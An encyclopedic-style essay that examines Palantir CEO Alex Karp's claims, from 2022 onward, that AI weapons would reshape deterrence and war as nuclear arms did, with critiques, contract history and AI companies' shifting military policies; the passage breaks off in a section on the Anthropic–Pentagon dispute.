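# Alex Karp's 2023 forecast that AI weapons would reshape deterrence and war

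## What Karp argued in 2022 and 2023

Alex Karp is the chief executive and a co-founder of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an opinion essay published in The New York Times on 25 July 2023, Karp (2023) compared artificial intelligence (AI) with the atomic bomb and urged the United States to press on with military uses of AI. Karp had been making parts of this case since December 2022, at times in stronger words, so the forecast consists of several claims made at different times and with different degrees of caution.

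### Palantir and its software

Peter Thiel, who had run the payments company PayPal, set up Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to see whether PayPal's methods for catching fraud could also find terrorists. The CIA's venture capital arm invested in the company. Wright (2023) writes in *The leading light in Kyiv's fight against war crimes* that Thiel chose Karp, who has a doctorate in German philosophy and no engineering background, to explain the company in layman's terms.

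For an army, the software combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted signals and reports from people on the ground into a single picture of the battlefield. Machine-learning models pick out likely targets. The software then compares the weapons within range and suggests one, which a user has to confirm. After the strike, a damage assessment goes back into the system to correct the models. Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to assessing the result the kill chain. The writer Bruno Maçães watched a demonstration at Palantir's London office and reported in TIME in July 2023 that the cycle took two or three minutes, compared with perhaps six hours under older methods. That figure comes from a visit to the vendor, so it is better read as the software's speed when everything works.

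Palantir's staff told Maçães that they had no interest in turning the tool into an autonomous agent. The company sells a decision-support system, in which software makes recommendations and a person decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Karp's phrase "A.I. weapons" is broad enough to cover both.

### The protests at Google and Microsoft

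Palantir was willing to do this work, unlike much of Silicon Valley, and Karp used two staff revolts as the examples in his essay.

The first concerned Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in April 2017. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the deputy secretary, Robert Work, gave the team its first job: computer vision that would detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. The Pentagon's advisers had told it to start with a narrow problem, rich in data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Video analysis fitted. Allen (2017) described analysts counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into spreadsheets, with a whole team working round the clock to get through a fraction of one drone's output. Colonel Drew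 Cukor, who led the project, spoke of 38 classes of object to begin with. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". (He added that the United States was already in an AI arms race, six years before Karp wrote the same.)

Google supplied some of the algorithms. In April 2018 some 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* has the full text. The signatories accepted that the software would not itself fly drones or launch weapons, but argued that the military could easily use it to help with both. They also warned that the contract would associate Google with firms "like Palantir, Raytheon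 and General Dynamics". Managers had told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million, while leaks showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year. According to The Intercept (2019), Google said on 1 June 2018 that it would let the contract lapse the following March.

In the essay, Karp described the project Google had left as "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations around the world". Documents from the time do not support this description. Google was working on software that found objects in drone video. Karp's description has some basis, since special operators were among the users. The Modern War Institute counts special operations forces among the key stakeholders in the Pentagon's turn to data and AI, including Maven, and the Maven team first deployed its algorithms with special operators in Somalia. But "critical" is hard to defend even for that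 use. Allen reported strong praise from military users at the end of 2017, whereas according to a later account in Lawfare, the operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Karp's wording fits the broader targeting system that Maven later became better than the contract Google gave up.

He also left out that Palantir replaced Google as the Pentagon's partner, which Gordon (2023) had noted six months before the essay in *Palantir's CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*. The Next Web (2019) had relayed a report that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video under the internal name "Tron".

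The Microsoft protest was smaller. In February 2019 more than 50 employees signed a letter against a $480 million contract to supply the Army with HoloLens headsets, which overlay computer images on the wearer's view. They wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons, a line Karp quoted. Microsoft kept the contract and said it remained committed to working with the military, according to O'Brien (2019), in *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war*. Karp mentioned the opposition but not the outcome, which rather weakens his example because Microsoft, a large technology company, was doing what he wanted.

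### The tactical nuclear remark

Karp made his most extreme comparison in an email, before the essay. In December 2022 David Ignatius, a columnist for The Washington Post, went to Kyiv, where Palantir showed him some of its technology with Karp's approval. Two Ukrainian officers took him through a map of the front at Bakhmut, with thermal images of artillery fire and a photograph of a Russian tank that a spy had uploaded. In *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, Ignatius quoted Karp's claim that advanced algorithmic warfare systems were now so powerful that having them "equates to having tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". Karp added that the public tended to underestimate this, but that America's adversaries no longer did.

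Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller nuclear weapons designed for use against forces in the field. Karp's remark is therefore about present fighting power when only one side has the software. He did not address what happens when both sides have it. Maçães thought that the battlefield would then be contested again and that the new technology might stop favouring the attacker. Ignatius, not Karp, drew the lesson about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm or failure. He wrote that China should think twice about Taiwan.

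Karp offered a milder version to The Daily Telegraph in April 2023. He told Wright that people had derided him for years for saying that the ability to wage algorithmic warfare "will in time be viewed" like the difference between having and lacking nuclear capacities. This version is a forecast of how people will see the technology, and "in time" leaves the date open.

### The pause letter and the interviews

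By April 2023, Karp's argument had new opponents. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable of the language models behind ChatGPT, in the middle of March. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

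The letter's signatories wrote that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and the letter does not mention weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that systems already on the market could stay in use and that very few developers would have to stop anything. They answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

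Karp disagreed, and he explained why most clearly in the Telegraph interview. If the West had no adversaries, he said, he would be "the first person arguing for a pause". He also said that authoritarian states find large language models much harder to build and use, which gives the West a structural advantage that it would surrender by stopping, even briefly. But if the advantage is structural, most of it should survive a six-month delay. Karp could answer that adversaries would use any delay to close the gap, but he gave no estimate of how large the gap was.

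Karp's company, Palantir, was then entering the market. Earlier in April, he had announced its new Artificial Intelligence Platform in a letter, with examples of military use, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare* (2023).

On 8 June the BBC broadcast an interview in which Karp was blunter. He said that many of the people asking for a pause were doing so "because they have no product". That was fair to the professors who had signed, but not to others such as Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made a popular image generator. Karp's more serious argument, reported in the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*, was that the race would not stop if the West slowed down, because no adversary could risk leaving it with the advantage. When the interviewer asked whether he wanted a race like that of the Cold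 War, Karp replied that one already existed and that the West was ahead. According to CNBC, he also told the BBC that the most important event in the race was the use of AI in war, not language models such as GPT-4.

### The op-ed of 25 July 2023

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in American cinemas four days before Karp's essay appeared. DT Next's *Not everyone is against AI weapons research*, a commentary that introduced the essay to readers, cites an interview in which Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their own "Oppenheimer moment". Fortune (2023) called Karp the latest of many to draw the parallel.

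Karp opened with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer told a government panel that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only after it has succeeded. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he said that the physicists had "known sin". Karp thought computing faced a similar choice. Governments and companies could rein in or halt the most advanced AI, or they could allow freer experimentation with a technology that had "the potential to shape the international politics of this century" as nuclear arms had shaped the last.

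Karp acknowledged that even the people who build language models were not clear on how or why the models work. He said the models' abilities were growing all the same, citing a test in which GPT-4 worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. He called fears about the technology "not unjustified" and said that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks", but he considered the idea of halting development misguided.

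Karp first questioned the motives of those who wanted restraint. He suggested that some of them might distrust the public's ability to weigh risks and rewards, and that readers should be sceptical of a Silicon Valley elite that had sold software as salvation for years and now wanted to stop research useful to medicine and the military. Neither point bears on whether a pause would make anyone safer. He also thought that the effort to police what chatbots say distracted from deeper risks.

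Karp wanted engineers and regulators to build "moats and guardrails" to limit AI programs' ability to connect, without human action, to electrical grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He also wanted them to build systems in which people and algorithms work together, with the algorithms subordinate to the people. This safety proposal covers some of the networks in which military AI would run, but Karp did not say who would enforce it or how it would work in a race in which each side fears delay.

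Karp wrote that an arms race had begun and that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" and would punish American hesitation. He offered no evidence here about what China or Russia was building. To link weapons to politics, he cited Thomas Schelling, the American economist and game theorist, who argued in the 1960s that a state can use force to take what it wants, or hold force in reserve and bargain with it. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," Schelling wrote. In his account, an opponent may give way to avoid violence, but only if it expects that violence. Karp concluded that durable peace often comes only from a credible threat of war.

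Schelling's condition complicates the comparison with the bomb. The whole world could see a nuclear explosion, but Karp wrote at the end of the essay that AI's capabilities were "far less visible" than the bomb's, though equally significant. He did not explain how an adversary would learn to fear something it could not see. He also did not connect a language model's skill at stacking eggs with the targeting software that would frighten an adversary. Six weeks earlier, he had told the BBC that military use mattered more than models like GPT-4.

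Karp also criticized engineers. He complained that many of them would write algorithms to place advertisements on social media but would not write software for the Marines. He argued that they owed a debt to the nation whose protection had made their fortunes possible. In his view, the state and the technology sector needed a "more intimate collaboration" if the United States and its allies were to keep an advantage over their adversaries.

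Karp acknowledged that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", since American and allied agencies used its software for target selection, mission planning and satellite reconnaissance. He considered the company's interests and the country's to be "fundamentally aligned". He gave no figures, but according to Gordon, Palantir's annual government revenue first passed $1 billion in 2022, so the policy Karp recommended would also bring his company more business.

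The essay closed with the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge work on a nuclear weapon. Supporters of a pause had already drawn on the same history. In March, the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023) had pointed readers to Szilard's 1945 petition, in which he and other scientists on the bomb project tried to restrain the bomb's use against Japan.

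### The Senate forums

That autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of meetings on AI with company heads, researchers and campaigners. Karp attended the first in September and discussed it on CNBC on the 21st, according to Benzinga's *Live On CNBC, Palantir Technologies CEO Alex Karp Weighs In* (2023). In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, prepared for a later session on national security, Karp (2023) acknowledged AI's "imposing benefits and risks to humanity" and warned that without proper standards the risks could outweigh the benefits. He still argued that a pause would be unwise, and now said it was also impossible.

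Karp was also more specific about money, asking the Pentagon to spend 1% of its budget on AI. Its 2024 budget request was $842 billion, with $1.8 billion, about 0.2%, set aside for AI. He wanted Congress to require the Pentagon to buy commercial AI software wherever a commercial product existed, a rule that would benefit Palantir. He wrote that without investment, the country risked falling behind, weakening its deterrence, and losing the next great power war if deterrence failed.

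### Four claims

These statements contain four claims that can be right or wrong independently of one another.

- The deterrence claim is that AI weapons will shape this century's international politics as nuclear arms shaped the last. Karp's own sentence was weaker, since he wrote of AI's "potential" to do so.
- The battlefield claim is the one from December 2022, that advanced algorithmic warfare equals having tactical nuclear weapons against an enemy with conventional arms.
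- The race claim is that adversaries will not pause military AI, so American hesitation will be punished.
- The collaboration claim is that the United States and its allies can keep their advantage only if the technology sector works more closely with the state.

In the op-ed, Karp gave no dates or probabilities and did not write that AI weapons will decide wars. He came closest to saying so seven months earlier, when he made the battlefield claim in an email to a columnist.

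## Objections to the nuclear comparison and Karp's later versions of it

### Replies in 2023

The day after Karp's essay appeared, David Meyer (2023) replied in Fortune's daily newsletter on the technology business. In *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, he told readers to "beware the power of self-interest" when people call for closer links between the American military and the technology sector. Karp had disclosed Palantir's stake and said its interests were aligned with the country's, but they can differ. Palantir earns money when the Pentagon buys its software, whether or not the software deters anyone. This is a reason to check Karp's argument but not to reject it, because Palantir could still be right about what the military needs.

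Meyer also conceded that China's military AI might be advancing fast enough to justify what Karp wanted, but said that if so, "the knockout evidence isn't public". This objection is harder to answer than the point about money, because the race claim depends on what adversaries are building, and Karp had cited nothing on that.

Finally, Meyer worried about customers abroad. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had outraged allies even under Barack Obama, and Donald Trump's first presidency had made the United States look less reliable. Technology companies that tied themselves to the American military could be in an awkward position if relations soured again. Karp wanted closer collaboration to keep both the United States and its allies ahead, so losing the allies' trust would work against that aim.

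Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also denounced calls for a pause in AI development, arguing that only China would gain from one. Meyer noted that Schmidt, like Karp, had money at stake, because his venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, a military AI company with Air Force contracts. Schmidt's argument supports Karp's opposition to a pause, but it has no bearing on whether AI weapons will deter as nuclear weapons do.

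Senator Edward Markey did not mention Karp but drew the opposite lesson from Oppenheimer in his Scientific American article *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. He recalled that Oppenheimer had wanted the United States to work even with its deepest antagonists to control nuclear technology, and that the government had built the hydrogen bomb instead. He wrote that "we will all lose" if countries rush to adopt military AI.

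The historical record only partly supports Markey, because the United States did propose international control, in the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan. One of these concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

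### How nuclear weapons deter

A nuclear state can deter a nuclear attack if it can survive a first strike and still do terrible damage to the attacker. Strategists call this a secure second-strike capability. As long as both sides have it, neither can strike first without suffering devastating retaliation.

In a podcast interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the United States cannot make Russia give up anything it considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. This holds even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger. Winter-Levy said that such contests depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of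 nerves", meaning which side will run the greater risk for what it wants. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every war or all coercion, but they limit how far either can go.

The nuclear threat works because its consequences are clear. A government knows that a hydrogen bomb would destroy its capital, and it cannot count on its defences to stop every missile.

### Whether software can do the same

Software is much harder to show to an enemy than nuclear weapons are. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. An essay on the limits of the nuclear analogy from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, recounts this episode and predicts that there will be no equivalent of the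 paper filter for AI. The essay is mainly about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, but the difficulty applies to targeting software too, because a satellite that can photograph missile silos can't show how good a targeting model is. A state can therefore exaggerate its software without much fear of exposure, so its rivals have reason to doubt it even when it is telling the truth.

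An observer who sees accurate strikes cannot easily tell how much of the accuracy came from the software and how much from drones, gunners or spies. This weakens the possible reply that the war in Ukraine has already demonstrated the software. The enemy also learns to hide from the software once it is used. The Modern War Institute describes Russian and Ukrainian troops setting out decoys that copy the look, radar signature and heat of real equipment.

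Software also spreads. Private companies lead in AI and have published many of the models on which others build, whereas the physicists of the Manhattan Project worked in isolation under state control. But the same essay cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through a society, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. Such gradual change is unlike the shock of Hiroshima, but the finding supports Karp's claim about collaboration, which concerns getting the state to adopt software that companies already know how to make.

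Finally, AI is not one weapon. Hatz reports that for this reason scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it may include a military arms race. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Karp's use of the term, since he was writing about weapons, but it applies more strongly to his comparison with the bomb. An adversary of the United States would have to fear the combined effect of better maps, faster targeting and cheaper drones, which would make its attacks more likely to fail.

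Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It is reasonable to expect it of good software, but armies practised it long before 1945. Few people would say that strong air defence shaped a century, though it deters in the same way.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who think the two technologies are too different. The analogy provides a vocabulary for strategy and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, even if AI is not much like a bomb. Karp's argument needs a closer likeness because he forecast that AI would affect world politics on the same scale as nuclear weapons. The differences are therefore a stronger objection to his forecast than to a scholar's use of the analogy to look for lessons.

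### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

AI could also matter as much as the bomb if it allowed one state to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The rival could then no longer retaliate, and the state with the AI could threaten it almost at will. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think this is unlikely.

Submarines are the main obstacle because an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean to find them. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for submarines, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help the attacker by combining data from thousands of sensors and picking out faint signals that people miss. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

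The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. If it has an independent 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it will locate all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). One missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and a machine-learning model could train on photographs of them, then search satellite images for the same vehicles. But Lalwani pointed out that cheap measures work against such a search, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers, and moving at night or under cloud. Missile defence has a similar problem, because decoys cost less than the interceptors sent to destroy them.

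Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on the networks that link leaders to their weapons is more plausible. It might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the launchers. However, the attacker could not test it on the real network without risking the war it hoped to win, and some states have arrangements for retaliating even if their leaders are cut off. A president would therefore have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on an untried system. If the system were 95% effective against an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, 50 would remain.

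Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that if AI improves faster than states can protect their arsenals, an arsenal could be vulnerable for a time. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching, for example with underwater drones that imitate submarines, but it also expects any lead to be brief and hard to measure. Both advise governments against talking about AI as a wonder weapon, because rivals who believe such talk may expand their nuclear forces. This advice applies to Karp's rhetoric, since Chinese planners who took him at his word would have reason to build more warheads as a precaution.

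### The versions of 2024

Karp returned to the comparison in a 2024 essay for The Washington Post, written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. The opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry*, describes the first atomic test and then discusses Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, who came to believe that only terror would stop nations from starting wars. Karp and Zamiska wrote that there had been "some version of peace" in the decades since 1945, but admitted that the handling of the bomb had nearly led to catastrophe dozens of times.

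Nobel hoped that dynamite would end wars, but it did not. His example counts against their case because it suggests that a weapon can be new, powerful and frightening without keeping the peace.

That August, Karp went further in a New York Times profile, which Fortune reported. He said the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran on three fronts, and that the Pentagon should develop autonomous weapons at full speed. He thought the military was very close to the point where "somewhat autonomous drones" that can kill become the most important weapons, and said this was already visible in Ukraine. A year earlier he had written about keeping algorithms subordinate to people. The word "somewhat" leaves room for a person in charge, but his emphasis had shifted from advisory software to partly autonomous weapons.

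Karp also said that a nuclear deterrent was now less effective because the West was very unlikely to use a nuclear bomb, while its adversaries might. He argued that when both sides have equal technology, the adversaries have "a huge advantage" because they have fewer scruples.

Karp was right that deterrence depends on will as well as weapons, which is Winter-Levy's point about nerves. But his argument does not distinguish between using nuclear weapons first and retaliating with them. A Western government may well be unwilling to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, but it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack on its own cities, and an enemy would be reckless to assume otherwise. His argument also implies that the adversaries' nuclear weapons still deter the West very effectively, which does not suggest that the bomb is losing its power.

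If scruples are the problem, the West needs a weapon it would be willing to use. Drones and targeting software may qualify, and a threat to use them would be more believable than a nuclear threat. But they are more usable because they do less harm, and in their essay Karp and Zamiska had based the case for peace on terror. Karp has not explained how the same weapons could be both as frightening as the bomb and easy enough to use.

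Connor Echols responded to this phase of Karp's argument in *Anatomy of a Silicon Valley Hawk* (2024), published in Nonzero, the author Robert Wright's newsletter. He described Karp as a man who calls AI dangerous but wants to forge ahead with it, and who sees world affairs as a life-or-death struggle between the West and an axis of evildoers. Karp's view was also attracting money. By an estimate Echols gave, venture capitalists put $35 billion into military technology start-ups in 2023, a fifth of all American venture investment that year. Echols asked whether these efforts would save the West or help to undo it.

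Stafford and colleagues, whose research is included in Hatz's review, modelled technology races and found that those between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. They also found that safety work can increase the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

### *The Technological Republic* and a new Manhattan Project

In *The Technological Republic* (February 2025), Karp and Zamiska dropped most of the caution of the 2023 op-ed, which had claimed only that AI weapons had the potential to reshape deterrence and war. They called one chapter "End of the Atomic Age" and predicted that swarms of drones and robots "will dominate the coming battlefield". In an adapted excerpt for The Free Press, they wrote that the atomic age "is now coming to a close" and that AI would drive "the decisive wars of the future". They predicted that aircraft carriers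 and fighter jets would become accessories to software, which would be this century's deterrent, as the atomic bomb was the last century's.

They were more careful about the past, writing that it would be unreasonable to credit a single weapon with all of the long absence of war between great powers. They gave some of the credit to American military supremacy. This weakens the parallel, because if the bomb did not keep the peace by itself, software would need more deterrent power than the bomb to keep the peace by itself.

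The excerpt also improves two weak examples from the op-ed. It describes Project Maven as a system for analysing reconnaissance imagery, which is much closer to what Google was working on, and adds that Microsoft "stood firm" when its employees objected.

The book's main proposal is a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States and its allies would build military AI and keep "exclusive control" of the most advanced kinds. William Hartung studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy* (2025), he asked how anyone would keep exclusive control. Some Americans had expected a permanent nuclear advantage after 1945, but nine countries now have the bomb. China has the money and talent to compete in AI.

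This objection is strong, partly because Karp himself supplies one of its premises. He claims that adversaries will build these weapons whatever the United States does, and if so, exclusive control cannot last. Toby Ord, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, recounts how Soviet spies got through the original Manhattan Project's security, and infers that rivals of a secret AI project would stay close behind. On the standard theory, peace between the nuclear powers also rested on each side's ability to destroy the other, whereas the book proposes that one side hold a monopoly.

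Hartung's other main argument is historical. The Pentagon and its suppliers promised miracles from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Ronald Reagan's missile shield and the networked warfare of the 1990s. In each case, he wrote, the technology failed, the enemy found a cheap countermeasure, or morale and local knowledge decided the war. He concluded that AI weapons "will fare no better". This is too confident, because past disappointments are a reason to distrust such promises but don't prove that every new weapon will fail. A weapon can also change how armies fight without winning wars alone.

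Hartung's argument about speed was stronger. He said the drive to destroy targets as fast as possible will push commanders to let software decide, and he quoted Frank Kendall, Joe Biden's Air Force secretary: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." If Kendall was right, the arms race Karp wants to win will erode human control of weapons, which he also wants to preserve.

The book's publisher printed praise from Schmidt, who called it "essential reading", from David Ignatius, the columnist who had received the tactical nuclear email, and from the biographer Walter Isaacson, who called it a "rallying cry". (Karp is a guest on Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*; Podnews, *Walter Isaacson's New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, 2026.) Their printed comments welcome the call for technologists to serve the nation but do not discuss whether software can deter.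 Laleh Khalili repeated the commercial objection of 2023 more sharply in the London Review of Books, writing that the book "effectively serves as a sales brochure".

### The 22 points of April 2026

In April 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on its X account. "The atomic age is ending," the company wrote, and the next era of deterrence will rest on AI. It said that AI weapons would be built and that the question was "who will build them and for what purpose". The post also repeated the 2023 line about adversaries who will not pause for "theatrical debates". According to Fortune (2026), the argument was aimed directly at employees who resist military work.

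The wording about the atomic age is no stronger than the book's, so Karp had already made the claim in its strongest form by February 2025. But the forecast he had made under his own name was now the declared position of a company that sells targeting software to armies.

Most of the criticism concerned the company's politics. The 22 points also call for undoing the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan and complain of a "hollow pluralism". DW's *Palantir* (2026) collected responses from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who compared the post to a tweet by Evil, and from Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called it "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to drop Palantir as a partner. Neither remark is about deterrence. Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic* came closer to that subject, arguing that the warnings about losing a digital arms race with China feed the anxieties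 of elites and do not try to persuade the public. Even if that is their purpose, the warnings could still be accurate.

The stronger evidence against the 2026 wording is that some nuclear states are using automation to strengthen their nuclear threats rather than replace them. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating if an attack cuts off the leadership, and is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an enemy endangered its command system. In *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss how automating the decision to launch could make a nuclear threat more credible, since no leader could lose their nerve at the last moment.

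## Military contracts, company refusals and calls to slow AI after 2023

Nobody can yet say whether the atomic age is ending. The collaboration and race claims are easier to test because they concern what technology companies and governments would do, and both have made many decisions about military AI since July 2023.

### Palantir's contracts and the Pentagon's budget

On 28 August 2023, five weeks after Karp's essay, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. The essay deserves little credit for this, because Karp was arguing for a policy that the government had already begun. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, Defense Secretary Ash Carter had gone to Stanford in 2015 to announce a new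 office for buying commercial technology, and other attempts to do this go back to the 1990s.

Palantir has gained a great deal from that policy. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. By May 2025 the contract ceiling for Maven was above $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. NATO's procurement agency announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for the alliance's military command, but did not publish the price. That August, the U.S. Army combined 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement, which allows purchases of up to $10 billion over ten years.

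These dollar figures, including the $10 billion, are the most that the buyer may order, and actual payments have been far smaller. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the Defense Department had paid Palantir at least $1.4 billion since 2008, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The gap may narrow, because Palantir's defence revenue grew by an average of 50% a year over the past decade.

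On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg strengthened the commitment with a memo saying that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The 2024 request for all the Pentagon's AI work, which Karp thought far too small, was $1.8 billion. Requested spending on AI is clearly rising, although the two requests may not cover the same kinds of spending and Congress can cut either.

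Larger budgets do not guarantee the advantage over adversaries that Karp wanted. CSIS reports that in April 2025 Congress's auditors examined the plan to connect the military services. They found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the plan, had not said how it would track progress towards concrete goals, and was letting the services duplicate one another's work.

### Investors' incentives

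The Bulletin examined nine AI companies that either had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in companies that did. The Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year. That is only about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion, but investors are betting on much more. PitchBook, a data company, counted $27 billion of venture capital going into defence technology in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025. (The estimate of $35 billion for 2023 that Echols cited either uses a broader definition or implies a fall in 2024.)

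Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London who studies military AI, argues that this money has changed how the Pentagon behaves. She says its new preference for speed, risk and scale follows the logic of the venture capital firms that fund the start-ups, and makes their investors "enormously rich". A venture fund can write off most of its companies if one becomes huge, but another product's success does not help soldiers whose weapon does not work. Schwarz wrote that "move fast and break things" is no motto for a conscientious military.

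The Pentagon's buying rules fit her description. The Pentagon increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting regulations. It signed about 1,700 of them in 2019 and about 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, urged the Senate in 2023 to encourage their use, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Frank Kendall, who had supported some of these agreements as the Pentagon's head of purchasing under Obama, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they carried a "risk of corruption" and that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to account.

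Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, said that many of the start-ups will fail but that public funding can keep growing as long as taxpayers remain convinced. Karp's claim about a race helps convince them, which gives investors a reason to repeat it even if it is false. Its popularity in Silicon Valley is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

### How AI companies changed their rules

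In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published policies. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. The same month, Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring its Claude models to classified networks. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first of the leading AI companies to deploy its models there.

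Google's reversal was the most striking because it had published AI principles ruling out weapons after its staff protested against Project Maven in 2018. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it. Karp had said much the same in 2023.

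Many employees still disagreed, and in 2026 nearly 1,000 people at Google and about a hundred at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. A staff letter had helped to end a contract in 2018, but in spring 2026 both companies signed agreements to put their AI on classified networks, as did Nvidia, SpaceX and others. OpenAI says that its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. By then, Karp's complaint about engineers who would not write software for the Marines still applied to some of the staff but no longer to company policy.

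### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the main exception, although it had never refused military work as such. In July 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon, which had accepted terms of service barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Tension with other parts of the government began that September, when Anthropic turned down contractors who wanted to use its tools for federal law enforcement, including surveillance of American citizens, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

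The open quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic began around January 2026, and the two sides disagree about its cause. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Palantir had reported that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir or any other partner beyond routine technical matters.

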